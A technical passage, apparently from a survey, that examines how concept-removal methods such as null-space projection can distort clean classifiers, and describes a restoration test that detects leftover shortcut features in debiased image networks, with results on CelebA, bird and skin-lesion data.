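Kumar and colleagues prove that even when the concept's own feature predicts the concept perfectly, a probe trained to separate the cases by the widest possible margin will still put weight on the task's evidence if that evidence also separates the cases closest to the boundary. This tilts the probe's direction away from the concept's own feature.

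In an invented example, each activation has two numbers, the real evidence *m* and the concept *c*, which tend to have the same sign. A clean classifier chooses class A whenever *m* is positive. The ideal direction to remove is (0, 1), but the probe finds (0.6, 0.8). Projecting out the probe's direction replaces *m* with 0.64*m* − 0.48*c*.

- A case at (1, 3) now has −0.80 as its first number, so the classifier chooses class B.
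- A case at (1, −3) has 2.08, so the classifier chooses class A.

Both cases have the same real evidence. The classifier's weights have not changed, but its answers now depend on the concept, which lowers the score of the class it normally goes with. After this step all activations lie on a single line, so projecting out that line as well would leave nothing.

Kumar and colleagues tested this on clean networks, which they had trained only on cases with one value of the concept. A good removal method should leave such a network unchanged. In a synthetic task, the network had to detect number words, and the concept was sentence length. Accuracy eventually fell to chance (50%) at every strength of correlation between sentence length and the label, and it fell faster when the correlation was stronger. Null-space projection also reduced a clean MNLI classifier to guessing whenever negation and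 the label were correlated in the data used for the removal.

Stopping the removal early doesn't solve the problem. At one correlation strength in the synthetic task, accuracy started to fall after about seven projections. By then, changing a sentence's length moved the classifier's probability by about 25 points, more than it had before the removal. A team that stopped at the first sign of a drop would have kept a model that relied more on sentence length than the original did.

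These results undermine *amnesic probing*, in which researchers remove a concept from a model and treat any drop in accuracy as evidence that the model was using it. Accuracy also dropped in the clean networks, which were not using the concept. Estimating the direction within a single class, as Delzer and Bender advise, should reduce the tilt. Kumar and colleagues' proof also assumes a frozen network, though their experiments used ordinary fine-tuned ones.

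For real data, where nobody can change the concept directly, they propose a *spuriousness score*:

|1 − (accuracy on conflicting cases) / (a clean model's accuracy on the same cases)|.

The original model in the worked example scores |1 − 32.1/80| = 0.60, and the clean correction scores zero. The correction that removes the artifact but weakens the real evidence scores 0.18, although its answers no longer depend on the artifact. The over-corrected model, which uses the artifact backwards, also scores 0.18. A rising score can therefore mean either that the model depends on the artifact or that its use of the real evidence has been damaged. The paper also reports that adversarial training, in which the network learns to defeat a probe, made a clean MNLI classifier use negation. The evidence for this is a rise in the same score, so some of that rise could be damage.

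### Bringing a removed shortcut back

A correction may also suppress a shortcut without disconnecting it from the model's decision. Lu and Ji (2026), in *Association Restoration Test*, check for this by amplifying whatever remains of the shortcut:

1. **Find a direction.** For each class, take held-out training images and record their activations just before the last layer. Subtract the class average, and remove half of what lies along the difference between the class averages. The direction *u* is the difference between the average of the images with the artifact and the average of those without it, scaled to length one.

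2. **Discard weak directions.** Keep *u* only if the two sets are more than half a standard deviation apart along it and each has at least 20 images.

3. **Restore.** Replace the activation *h* of each test image by *h* + 2*u* *u*ᵀ(*h* − μ), where μ is the average for the image's class. This triples the image's distance from the class average along *u*.

4. **Classify.** Run the model's own last layer on the result and count the errors.

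If accuracy on the worst group falls and the network gives more of the conflicting cases the label that the shortcut suggests, its last layer can still use the shortcut. Lu and Ji tested nine versions of an image network, including an ordinarily trained one, on three datasets. The table gives some of their results for detecting blond hair in portraits (CelebA), where gender is the shortcut. A-NegGrad+ and A-SSD adapt methods for making a network forget part of its training data.

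| Method | Worst group before | Worst group after | Rise in shortcut errors (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 36.7% | 13.9% | 17.2 |
| Retraining on equal groups | 80.6% | 77.9% | 9.8 |
| Deep feature reweighting | 81.7% | 57.2% | 15.6 |
| A-NegGrad+ | 81.8% | 46.1% | 19.0 |
| A-SSD | 81.1% | 33.3% | 21.4 |

Four of the corrected networks had almost the same worst-group accuracy, about 81%. Amplifying the shortcut hardly affected the one completely retrained on equal groups, but it pushed the A-SSD network's accuracy below the ordinarily trained network's starting accuracy.

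On each dataset, probes recovered the artifact from the corrected networks about as well as from the ordinary one (on bird pictures, 84.6% on average against 85.0%), so they could not have distinguished these networks. The networks differed in how easily the artifact could influence their last layers.

Controls partly support the method. Amplifying random directions, or directions computed from shuffled artifact labels, lowered worst-group accuracy by at most 1.2 points on average. Amplifying the difference between the classes lowered it by 18 to 28 points, about as much as the real test did, but caused almost no extra shortcut errors. A rise in shortcut errors is therefore a more specific sign of the shortcut than a drop in accuracy.

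The size of the drop also depends heavily on how much of the difference between the class averages the first step removes. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy fell by an average of 38.7 points when Lu and Ji removed none of that difference, 32.2 when they removed half, and 1.9 when they removed all of it. Either most of the shortcut lies along that difference, which is plausible when gender and hair colour are correlated, or the test partly measures general disruption of the classes. The test also uses each image's true label to pick its direction. With the predicted label, the effect was weaker but still substantial.

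Restoration is a stress test, and the signal it uses may be stronger than any the network receives in use. Passing the test doesn't prove that the shortcut is gone, because the network may still contain it in a form that a linear direction misses. Drops in worst-group accuracy are also hard to compare between networks that start at different levels. On the bird pictures, the ordinarily trained network lost only 7.3 points, fewer than several corrected networks, because its worst-group accuracy was already at 11.8%.

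Lu and Ji repeated the test on skin lesions, after adding date stamps to the training images, mainly those of melanoma. Worst-group accuracy fell 31.8 points for deep feature reweighting, while the network retrained on balanced data remained largely stable. Lu and Ji also tried to make the A-NegGrad+ network pass the test by refitting its last layer on both normal and amplified activations. On CelebA, amplification no longer hurt the refitted network, but its worst-group accuracy on unaltered activations fell from 81.8% to 50.6%.
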